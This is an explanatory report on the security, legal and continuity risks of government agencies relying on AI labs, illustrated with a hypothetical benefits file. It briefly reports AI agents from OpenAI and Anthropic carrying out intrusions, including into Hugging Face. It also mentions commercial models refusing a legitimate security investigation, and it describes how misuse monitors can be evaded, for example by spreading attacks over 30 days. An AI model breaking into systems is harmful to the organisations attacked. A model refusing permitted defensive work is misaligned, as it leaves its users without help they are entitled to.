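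Models from different labs may also share weaknesses. Labs build them in similar ways from overlapping data, so a hidden instruction in a pay stub that fools one model may well fool another. When one service stops, its customers turn to the others, so a backup may be overloaded just when an agency needs it.

### When one break-in exposes many agencies

Sharing a provider carries a different risk for confidentiality than for availability. Files usually survive an outage, but a leak can't be undone and may go unnoticed for months.

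Suppose ten agencies keep records with outside providers, each provider has a 5% chance of a breach each year, and a breach exposes everything the provider holds. The agencies could use ten separate providers whose breaches are independent, or all share one.

| In a given year | Ten separate providers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agencies breached | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that no agency is breached | 59.9% | 95% |
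| Chance that exactly one is breached | 31.5% | 0 |
| Chance that two or more are breached | 8.6% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten are breached | About one in ten trillion | 5% |

The average is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 in both cases. But a single breach at a shared provider could expose all ten agencies' records, while separate providers would have to suffer ten independent breaches in one year, which has a probability of 0.05¹⁰.

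With separate providers, at least one agency would have a breach in about two years out of five, compared with one year in twenty under the shared provider. Sharing therefore suits a minister who wants the fewest scandals, but not one whose priority is avoiding a national disaster. The head of any single agency has no reason to prefer either arrangement, because her own risk is 5% either way. Only someone responsible for the whole government, such as the central buyer that negotiates the deals, has a reason to pay for separate providers.

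Losing ten agencies' records at once is probably more than ten times as bad as losing one agency's. A thief who has one person's tax, health and benefits records can combine them to learn things that no single file would reveal. All ten agencies would also need investigators and replacement systems at the same time. And a provider with ten agencies' records attracts more determined attackers, so its risk of a breach may rise above 5%.

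The example exaggerates the difference in two ways. Separate providers are never fully independent. If all ten share a component with a 1% yearly chance of exposing everyone, the chance of losing all ten is at least 1%. A breach at a shared provider also may not reach every customer. The group that stole Microsoft's key is known to have entered only a small fraction of the mailboxes it could have opened.

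### The case for and against several suppliers

Large providers can afford better defences because a team that watches for intruders around the clock costs about the same whether it protects one agency or ten. If ten agencies pooled their money on one provider and cut its yearly risk of a breach from 5% to 1%, the average number of agencies breached each year would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The chance of all ten being breached in the same year would be 1%, far higher than with separate providers, but many governments might reasonably accept it.

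It is less certain that large providers use this advantage. Anthropic could move far more engineers to security work than a small host employs, and the hosts where Dragos found thieves had not noticed them. Microsoft had more money than any of them but still lost track of an old key. A large budget makes good security possible, but an agency needs evidence that the provider has spent it well.

Each extra supplier also gives attackers another way in. The added risk depends on what the agency sends to the second supplier. The table assumes two independent suppliers, each with a 5% yearly chance of a breach that exposes everything it holds.

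| Arrangement | Chance that some files leak | Chance that all files leak | If one provider goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 5% | 5% | Work stops |
| Every file goes to both | 9.75% | 9.75% | Work continues |
| Half the files go to each | 9.75% | 0.25% | Half the work stops, unless the other can take over |
| Second provider on standby, holding no files | 5% | 5% | Work resumes after a switch |

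Sending every file to both providers makes the service more reliable but nearly doubles the risk of a leak. Splitting the files between them makes a small leak more likely and a total loss much less likely. For most benefits offices, the best option looks like a standby provider that holds no files until it is needed, because it protects against outages and adds hardly any risk to confidentiality until the office uses it. The standby would also help if a government barred the main supplier. But the office has to test switching to it regularly, since an untested standby may not work.

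A gateway that lets an agency switch between several models can itself become a single point of failure, because it holds the keys to all of them and can read every prompt. Attackers tampered with one such gateway, LiteLLM, in early 2026. An agency that installed it to avoid depending on one lab could have exposed its keys to every lab at once.

Adding suppliers also adds supervision, because the agency has to check each one's contract, security reports and subprocessors. GAO's audits show that some federal agencies already struggle to monitor their cloud systems, and an agency that can't keep up with one lab's reports will not be safer using three labs.

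### Schneier and Sanders on who should own the infrastructure

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders object to concentration for a broader reason. In their essay on data centres, they call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the greatest existential risk facing society. They argue that the companies want to capture the value of entire industries, from software to legal services, and use their money to get their way in politics. They want states to regulate AI, governments to tax AI computing, and the public to have models of its own.

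Their argument bears on what happens after an outage or breach, though it isn't about either. A government that can't do without a company will find it hard to punish that company for a failure. After the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in July, critics from both US parties blamed President Trump's ties to the industry for a weak response. The Korea Times reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation makes the worry reasonable, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI got lenient treatment.

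In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose splitting the two labs if they fail financially. National laboratories would take over the research, and the computing would become a regulated utility, like water or electricity, under local or regional ownership.

Public ownership would change who controls the labs but would not by itself remove a single point of failure. If every agency used a nationalised OpenAI, one break-in could still expose them all. The government is not obviously a safer owner, either. The two writers conceded in 2023 that it did not keep people's data perfectly secure (Berkman Klein Center, 2023), and the OPM breach supports their point. Regional ownership of the computing is more promising, because a fault in one region could leave the others running. That would fail if the regions all installed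 the same update at once, as Cloudflare's machines did.

Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, also calls for strong antitrust enforcement. He points to Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built on public computers, as an alternative to the commercial labs. More competitors would lower the concentration index, but each might have less to spend on security, and they could all still rent from the same three cloud providers.

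Smaller models are the part of this programme that an agency could use without waiting for Congress. Schneier and Sanders note that some open-weight models already run on an ordinary laptop. Such a model won't match Claude or ChatGPT, but if it can read a pay stub on a computer in the benefits office, the caseworker can keep working when the cloud service is down, and Dana's file never has to leave the building.

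## Can a court, a government or a bankruptcy expose the data or end the service?

A lab can have excellent security and still lose control of a customer's files. A judge can order it to keep chats it promised to delete, and investigators can demand copies. A government can forbid its agencies from using the lab's services. If the company goes bankrupt, its customers' data may pass to whoever buys the business.

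### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without proper payment. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep all its chat logs so that the newspaper could look for evidence of copying, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. OpenAI normally deleted users' content after 30 days. It appealed, and its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the order an overreach.

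The court thought even short-lived data could matter, because the logs that survived ordinary deletion might not be representative. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court also refused to reconsider because it thought it was too early to judge whether the burden on OpenAI was proportionate.

The Decoder reported that the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and to API customers without a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI told customers that the court had excluded ChatGPT Enterprise in a May 27 clarification. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had no stored prompts from them to preserve.

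Suppose Dana Reyes's caseworker had pasted her file into a personal ChatGPT account that June and deleted the chat the same afternoon. The caseworker would have expected the file to be gone within a month, but OpenAI would have had to keep it. OpenAI would also have had to keep the file if the office's software supplier had sent it through an ordinary API account, and the office may not have known what kind of account its supplier had.

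Both sides eventually asked the court to end the arrangement, and an order of October 9, 2025 released OpenAI from saving new logs as of September 26. The news organisations suing OpenAI could still access the logs it had already saved, except those of users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to TechRound. OpenAI also had to keep data from any account the newspaper had flagged (Willison, 2025). In November the court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million consumer chats with identifying details removed. Removing names may not hide someone like Dana if the chat describes her illness, her job and her town.

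The enterprise exemption is the weaker of the two. The judge left enterprise customers out, but a judge in a case about business use might decide differently. Zero retention is safer because the data doesn't exist, though a judge could conceivably order a lab to start saving it. In 2007 a California court ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to start saving data that had existed only in its servers' memory.

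### The CLOUD Act and data stored abroad

Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, a provider under US jurisdiction that receives a warrant must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. The law settled a dispute over emails Microsoft kept in Ireland, which the company had argued an American warrant couldn't reach.

An American court can therefore order OpenAI to produce a British claimant's file even if it is stored in Britain, as long as OpenAI can retrieve it. A European company with enough business in the United States may face such orders too. For Dana, who lives in the United States, the law changes little, because federal investigators could already serve a warrant on the lab without going through her state office.

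The act doesn't let American officials browse foreign databases. Investigators generally need a warrant to get the content of someone's files, so they must persuade a judge that the files probably contain evidence of a crime. The judge can also forbid the provider to tell its customer about the warrant, so a foreign agency might not learn for years that investigators had read its records. Intelligence agencies have separate powers.

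A provider can challenge a demand, but the act's own procedure for conflicts with foreign law covers only countries that have a data agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to sign one. European data protection law doesn't treat a foreign court's order as sufficient grounds for handing over personal data, so a company that complies with an American order could break European law.

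France has gone furthest in trying to avoid the problem. Its SecNumCloud certificate requires a cloud provider to have its headquarters in the EU and caps non-European ownership. A 2024 law requires French state bodies to protect their most sensitive data from access by non-European authorities when they use commercial clouds. French companies have set up ventures that run Microsoft's and Google's software under French control. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has instead moved its email from Microsoft to open-source software.

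The French ventures should make American demands for data much harder to enforce. They offer less protection against the service ending, because they still need updates from Microsoft or Google, and the US government could order those companies to withhold them.

The American companies reply that they almost never receive such demands. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. Amazon reported the same year that, since it began counting in 2020, it had not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States.

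That is good evidence that ordinary criminal investigations seldom reach foreign governments' files. It is weaker evidence about spying, because US law lets companies report the number of national security demands only in broad ranges. It also can't show what a future administration will ask for. A European health ministry might reasonably accept the risk for routine letters but not for the records of soldiers or judges.

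### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Claude was the first AI model approved for use on classified US military networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In negotiations over adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions.

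Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* describes a meeting in late February 2026 at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with one of two seemingly contradictory designations. He would either use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to designate the company as essential to national security, or designate it a supply chain risk.

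On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. Within hours Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic's AI* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that the military should not have to call Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for permission to shoot down a swarm of enemy drones. It also quotes Amodei, who accepted that the military makes military decisions but said that a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values and that others were beyond what current models could do reliably.

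A government has good reason not to depend on a product whose maker might refuse a task in an emergency, and a company can reasonably decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. Normally they would just not sign a contract. The lawsuits are about whether the Pentagon could go further and label the company a security risk.

Anthropic sued twice because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The table's sources are Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

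| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude to block military tasks |
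| Source | Mondaq | ETV Bharat |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless". She found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works and had not given the company a chance to correct the mistake. The court majority in Washington had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on a company's actions, whatever its motives.

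The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The law firm criticizes the ruling and asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying would also count as a risk. Its concern is reasonable, because every lab trains its own models and can update them. But the court also relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude and on tasks the model had reportedly refused.

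On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

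For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Contractors may also have to identify and report where they use Claude in government work. The September ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. GSA took Anthropic off its main purchasing schedule in February but had expanded its Claude deal by the end of October.

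The February order, which arose from a dispute about weapons, didn't apply to state offices like Dana's. But if the company that makes the caseworker's software also sells to the military, it might drop Claude for all its customers, because that is simpler than maintaining two versions. The office would then have to change models.

The Pentagon's case was about whether Claude would do what the military wanted, and neither ruling depended on a leak of customers' data. So the designation is poor evidence about whether Anthropic can keep a benefits file confidential.

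### What it cost agencies to replace Claude

The Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025 under the one-dollar deal. Less than three months later, it told them it was switching Claude off but would preserve their history, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

Other civilian agencies seem to have had less trouble. About 100 Treasury engineers were using Anthropic's products for coding, and a spokesman said they had moved easily to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The State Department's internal chatbot, which thousands of staff use, was built on several models, so the department could remove Claude and keep the service. It wasn't clear whether NASA had a replacement ready for its two Claude chatbots, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

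The change was harder for the Pentagon. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, an official said in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Palantir's Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the phase-out. Some users delayed the change because they expected the two sides to settle.

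Saunders's estimate may have been too pessimistic. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September 11, the Pentagon was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, about seven months after the order. The Treasury's account may be too optimistic, since its secretary had just publicly endorsed the ban. None of these accounts gives a total cost.

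The difference between the Treasury and the Pentagon probably comes from what each had built around the model. A programmer can change coding assistants in a day, but a system that handles classified material needs new approvals, and somebody has to rewrite and test its instructions. A benefits office is somewhere in between. It should test a new model on old files before relying on it, because a model that misreads overtime pay could put Dana over the income limit.

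Anthropic says the ban cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A smaller company might have gone bankrupt, which would have affected its other customers too.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and AI staff, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Families had sued it over the deaths of children. Disney had hired most of Character.AI's employees in September and let them keep the service running during the sale.

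The company proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such a sale gives the buyer the business without most of the old company's debts and legal disputes. The assets included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists and doctors.

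Forty-two attorneys general objected to the planned auction on November 23, arguing that the proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The buyer could also resell the data. The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose its offer as the starting bid, and the contract named no parent company or investors.

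Character.AI had told users that it did not sell personal information for money, but its privacy policy allowed it to disclose information during a sale of the company. Because of this ambiguity, the judge ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, who reports independently to the court on how a sale would affect customers' privacy (Crowell & Moring, *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The judge chose the narrower role that the company proposed over the broader one that the states wanted (Sullivan, *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*, 2026).

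Smirks and Pangs won the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) confirmed that user data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The company denied that this was a sale to a data buyer and said the data was moving so that people could keep using their accounts and reading their old chats.

This argument has some merit, because most users would be annoyed to lose their history, and a buyer who runs the same service has less reason to misuse the data than a data broker would. But the states objected that nothing in the proposed terms would hold the buyer to that purpose. The exclusion of children's accounts suggests that the objections had some effect.

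The winning bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. That is less than $1.20 per US account, and it also pays for the brand, the app and the AI models. The sale still needs the judge's approval. On December 3, the states and the ombudsman asked to delay the hearing by a week, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026).

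### What a government contract would have to add

Character.AI sold its product to consumers. OpenAI and Anthropic are far larger, seem unlikely to fail soon, and have contracts that already limit how they use business customers' data. But an agency may also use a small software company or inference provider that could run out of money as quickly as Character.AI did.

Dana might have less protection in such a bankruptcy than Character.AI's users had. US bankruptcy law provides for the privacy ombudsman to protect people who gave their details to the company while buying something for personal or household use. Dana gave her details to a state office, which sent them to the company. A judge might still listen to the state's objections, but the state would be safest putting its protections in the contract before anything goes wrong.

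The contract should state that the files belong to the agency and that the company holds them only to provide the service and can't include them in a sale. If the agency agrees to let a buyer take over the service, the buyer should have to accept the same limits on use and resale. These terms should also apply to an ordinary merger, where there would normally be no judge or ombudsman to protect the data.

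American courts often refuse to enforce a clause that cancels a contract automatically when a company files for bankruptcy, so such a clause gives the agency limited protection. The contract should let the agency retrieve and delete its files at any time, and the agency should do so regularly while the company still has staff to carry out the requests. Deletion has to cover backups and copies held by subprocessors. The contract should also require early warning of serious financial trouble and several months' help with moving to another provider, though an insolvent company may be unable to provide that help.

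The contract can require the company to tell the agency about a court order or government demand before complying, where the law allows, to refer investigators to the agency, and to challenge demands that are too broad. It can't override a valid order or a secrecy requirement. A short retention period works better against all of these risks, because a company can't hand over or sell a file it no longer has. Encryption keys that only the agency holds could also protect stored copies.

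No contract can stop a president from banning a lab. The agency can prepare by keeping its prompts, test files and records of past decisions on its own systems, in a form that another model can use. The State Department was able to drop Claude quickly because it had already built its chatbot to work with other models.

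## Which technical arrangements limit what a lab can see?

Some technical arrangements withhold part or all of a file from a lab, whereas a promise to delete the file still lets the lab read it first. The weakest arrangement hides the applicant's name, and the strongest runs the model on the government's own machines, so the lab has no access to the file.

### Removing names from the file

An agency can replace identifying details before a prompt leaves its network. Software on the network's gateway finds names, addresses and account numbers, replaces each with a label, and keeps a list of which label stands for which detail. The model works on the labelled text, and the gateway puts the original details back into the answer. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal details, can run on the agency's own computers, so the lab doesn't have to receive the original text.

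Dana Reyes's file might change like this:

| Detail | In the original | In the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Dana Reyes | Applicant 1 |
| Date of birth | April 9, 1984 | Aged 40 to 44 |
| Address | 18 Mill Street | Address 1 |
| Employer | The town's school district | Employer 1 |
| Pay | $1,450 a month | $1,450 a month |
| Diagnosis | Bipolar disorder | Bipolar disorder |
| Doctor's remark | Ms Reyes has driven a school bus since her divorce and struggles with early shifts | Applicant 1 has driven a school bus since her divorce and struggles with early shifts |

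Dana's pay and diagnosis stay in the prompt because the caseworker asked about them. The doctor's remark stays because it is medical evidence, but it also identifies her. The lab knows which office sent the prompt. Suppose that office serves a town with 20,000 adults. About 10,000 are women, and perhaps 8% of those, or 800, are in their early forties. If one in 200 of them drives a school bus, four are left, and if one in four of those is divorced, only Dana is left. A neighbour who got hold of the prompt could identify her and learn her diagnosis. Her employer could find her by searching its payroll for $1,450.

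Exact dates are even more revealing. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and postal code were enough to single out 87% of Americans. The gateway could blur more details, but the model would then have less evidence to summarise. It often helps more to send less data, since the income check, for example, doesn't need the doctor's letter.

The software also misses some identifying details. If each file has 20 and the filter catches each one 99% of the time, it will catch all 20 in about 82% of files (0.99²⁰). Of 8,000 files sent in a month, more than 1,400 would still contain at least one identifying detail. A post at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, promotes a competing approach but fairly criticizes redaction as incomplete and prone to leaks.

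Removing names is still worth doing, because a criminal who copies prompts in bulk, as happened at the hosts Dragos tested, probably won't try to work out who each applicant is. A foreign intelligence service interested in Dana's sister might make that effort.

### Zero data retention with automated monitoring

Under zero data retention, the lab's computers still process the whole file, and misuse is harder to catch. Suppose a criminal steals the benefits office's access key and uses it to prepare a cyberattack in 300 requests. Each request might look like ordinary programming, and a filter that discards each request after checking it can't connect them. Anthropic says attackers also send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A lab can spot such patterns only if it stores prompts, and stored prompts can be stolen.

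Anthropic responded in September 2026 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves stored records to the customer's storage. It opened to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. When a caseworker sends Dana's file to Claude, the system writes an encrypted record to the agency's cloud account and deletes its temporary copy. The agency holds the encryption keys. The record must still be kept for 30 days, and Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, periodically scans the stored data for signs of an attack, as Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

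If the software finds something suspicious, it creates a report called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the report gives the type of harm and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but not their text. The agency's security staff then investigate. Anthropic also gets an alert, but its employees can't open the prompts.

"Zero retention" here means that Anthropic keeps no copy, but the agency still has one in its own storage. A thief who stole Anthropic's logs would no longer find Dana's file in them. But the agency now has to protect the storage and the keys itself. It also has to find people to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out.

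Those people may find the alerts hard to investigate. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the safety records can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning, but in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. An office that wants to read a flagged transcript will probably need its own log of prompts, which is one more copy of Dana's file to protect.

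EFS also has gaps. On Anthropic's own platform, it covers requests through the main programming interface but not uploaded files, batched requests or Anthropic's hosted agents, so a medical letter in Anthropic's file store would stay there. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in that company's environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Microsoft's cloud is not yet supported. An attacker who spreads the work over more than 30 days could presumably escape notice.

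During the EFS rollout, some customers can use Anthropic's Fable models with ordinary zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this option as temporary and reserves Anthropic's right to withdraw it. An agency that relies on it should have an alternative ready.

OpenAI began rolling out a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in September. Customers store the content themselves, though OpenAI is developing an option to store it on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The one exception is that if software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, even under zero retention, because US law requires companies to report such material. The exception is justified, but a benefits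 office that handles disabled children's medical photographs should know about it.

If OpenAI withdraws zero retention from a customer to investigate or prevent severe misuse, its staff may also read content that its software has flagged.

### Why customer-held keys stop at the model

Encryption protects Dana's file while it is being sent and while it is stored, but the file has to be decrypted before an ordinary model can process it. A language model converts words into numbers and does arithmetic on them, so scrambled words would produce a meaningless answer. Some methods can compute on encrypted data, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's ordinary services don't use them.

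An agency can have the data OpenAI stores for it encrypted with keys that the agency keeps in a separate key service at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. When a caseworker reopens a saved conversation, OpenAI's system uses that service to unlock it, decrypts the text into memory and passes it to the model. The encryption protects the data if someone steals the disk, but an attacker who has taken over the running system can read whatever it is processing and may be able to unlock more files in the same way.

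An agency that controls the encryption key for its stored files can shut off access by disabling the key, which is useful if the lab has a breach or goes bankrupt. A log of every use of the key could also show somebody unlocking thousands of files at 3 a.m. For a foreign government, keeping the key outside the lab's control makes it harder for an American court to get readable copies of stored files. None of this hides a new prompt from the lab, because the lab's system has to decrypt it to answer.

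### Government-only clouds

A government-only cloud changes who can access the decrypted text. US citizens on American soil operate Amazon's GovCloud, for example, on machines separate from those that serve ordinary customers. If an agency runs Claude there through Bedrock, Anthropic can't access Dana's file, but Amazon's systems still decrypt it.

Running a model in a government cloud protects data better against a curious employee at the lab or a break-in at its offices. It does much less against someone who steals a caseworker's login, because the thief gets the caseworker's access. A fault in software shared by the government and commercial clouds could also affect both. The newest models often reach government clouds late, so an agency may have to use an older one.

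Clouds for classified work have no connection to the public internet. That isolation would block many of the attacks that succeeded in 2026, but it would also cut a benefits office off from the applicants who send it documents.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing tries to close the gap that ordinary encryption leaves, by protecting the file while the model is using it. It depends on remote attestation, a way for a distant computer to prove which software it is running. For Dana's file, the process would go roughly like this:

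1. The server sets aside an area of memory. The processor encrypts everything in it with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who looks at that memory sees only scrambled data.
2. As software loads into this area, the processor calculates its fingerprint, a number that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip's maker can vouch for. The graphics chips that do most of the model's work have to prove their identity too.
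4. The agency's gateway checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has agreed to trust.
5. If everything matches, the gateway opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory, and only then sends the file.

The model processes the file in an isolated environment and returns an encrypted answer. The lab and the cloud host keep the machines running but can't see the data being processed there.

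Confidential computing can also protect a lab's model from its customers. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which the lab releases the key to its model only after the server passes the checks, and the weights are decrypted only inside protected memory. *Confidential Inference Paper*, which sets out design principles from Anthropic, covers both users' data and model weights. In principle, a lab could therefore let a government run a secret model on government hardware without giving it a usable copy.

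The extra checks needn't slow the model much. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a prototype that checks the processor and the graphics chip together. The prototype's own steps added less than 10% to the time the graphics chip took to run the model. That figure excludes any slowdown from the protected hardware itself, and the test used a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

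Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already use versions of it, but that users still have to trust the chip maker, the companies that carry their traffic and the systems that look for abuse. Someone with physical access to the server may also be able to attack the chips. In a 2025 attack called TEE.fail, academic researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract cryptographic keys, including Intel's attestation keys, from the protected memory of Intel and AMD machines.

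OpenAI is testing its own version, Private Inference, with a small group of companies, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). IT之家 reported that OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design, the price or a launch date. Governments can't yet judge how well it works, and most can't use it.

Labs also have to decide what to do when they can't see a problem. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds these systems, lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the difficulties. If automated monitoring wrongly cut off a benefits office, OpenAI's staff couldn't read the prompts to correct the mistake unless the office chose to share them. Each update also changes the software's fingerprint, so somebody has to check the new version before the gateway accepts it.

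### The NEAR AI breach

NEAR AI offered confidential computing for government work and had promised that even it could not access data in its protected environment. In August 2026 it pointed out a weakness in how the industry used attestation, which provides evidence that machines are secure. The company that runs the machines usually also checks that evidence, and the customer has to accept its word (NEAR AI, 2026). NEAR AI brought in an Intel service to check the evidence independently.

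The attacker who could watch confidential requests on one of NEAR AI's servers that November got in through a flaw in SGLang, the free software that ran the company's models. The flaw let the attacker run code inside the protected environment. The memory encryption still worked, but it hides data only from what is outside that environment, and SGLang was inside and had to read each request to answer it.

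A customer who correctly ran an independent check of the fingerprint could still have sent Dana's file to a server that an attacker was watching. Attestation can confirm that a server loaded the expected version of SGLang, but that version had the flaw.

According to The Block, the attacker also took account details for about 100 users and accessed 18 AI agents and their chat histories on an older system that never had the hardware protection. Confidential computing on a provider's main service therefore does not necessarily protect its other products. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had accessed stored private chats or uploaded files.

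Confidential computing is still worth using despite the breach. It protects against a dishonest administrator or a break-in elsewhere on the host, and NEAR AI publishes the code of its confidential system, so outsiders can look for flaws. But the breach suggests that the software inside the protected area should be as small as possible, because any flaw there exposes everything the software can read.

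### Running an open-weight model on government machines

If the benefits office runs an open-weight model on its own computers, as Moore recommends, Dana's file does not have to go to a lab or a cloud host. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Commercial models had refused the task because their safeguards misclassified the investigation as hacking. None of the stolen credentials in the logs had to leave Hugging Face's systems, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

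The office would give up some capability by using an open-weight model such as Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, 2026. In Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Ergo cost a tenth as much but failed more than twice as often. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, also beat Ergo on two coding tests. The gap may be small for the office's work, because reading a pay stub is much easier than most programming. The office can measure it by running Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5 on a few hundred old cases.

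The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 2 terabytes. Compressed to a quarter of that size, they would still need seven graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting memory for the files the model processes.

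Self-hosting suits a large agency better than a small one because most of its costs stay the same however many files the agency processes. In an invented example, an office handles 100,000 files a year on machines that cost $400,000 and last four years, and it spends $150,000 a year on staff and electricity. That comes to $250,000 a year, or $2.50 a file. If ten such offices shared the machines at the same total cost, the price would fall to 25 cents a file, but a break-in could then expose all ten.

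Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A model's weights can't send Dana's file to China by themselves, and the office can block the server's outgoing traffic. The office can't as easily rule out that someone trained the model to behave badly in rare situations. US sanctions are another risk. According to tportal's *Nakon incidenta*, the Treasury secretary has threatened to sanction Chinese companies that copy American models, which might stop American cloud companies from charging to run those Chinese companies' models. Weights that an agency has already downloaded would still run on its own machines, but the agency might not get updates.

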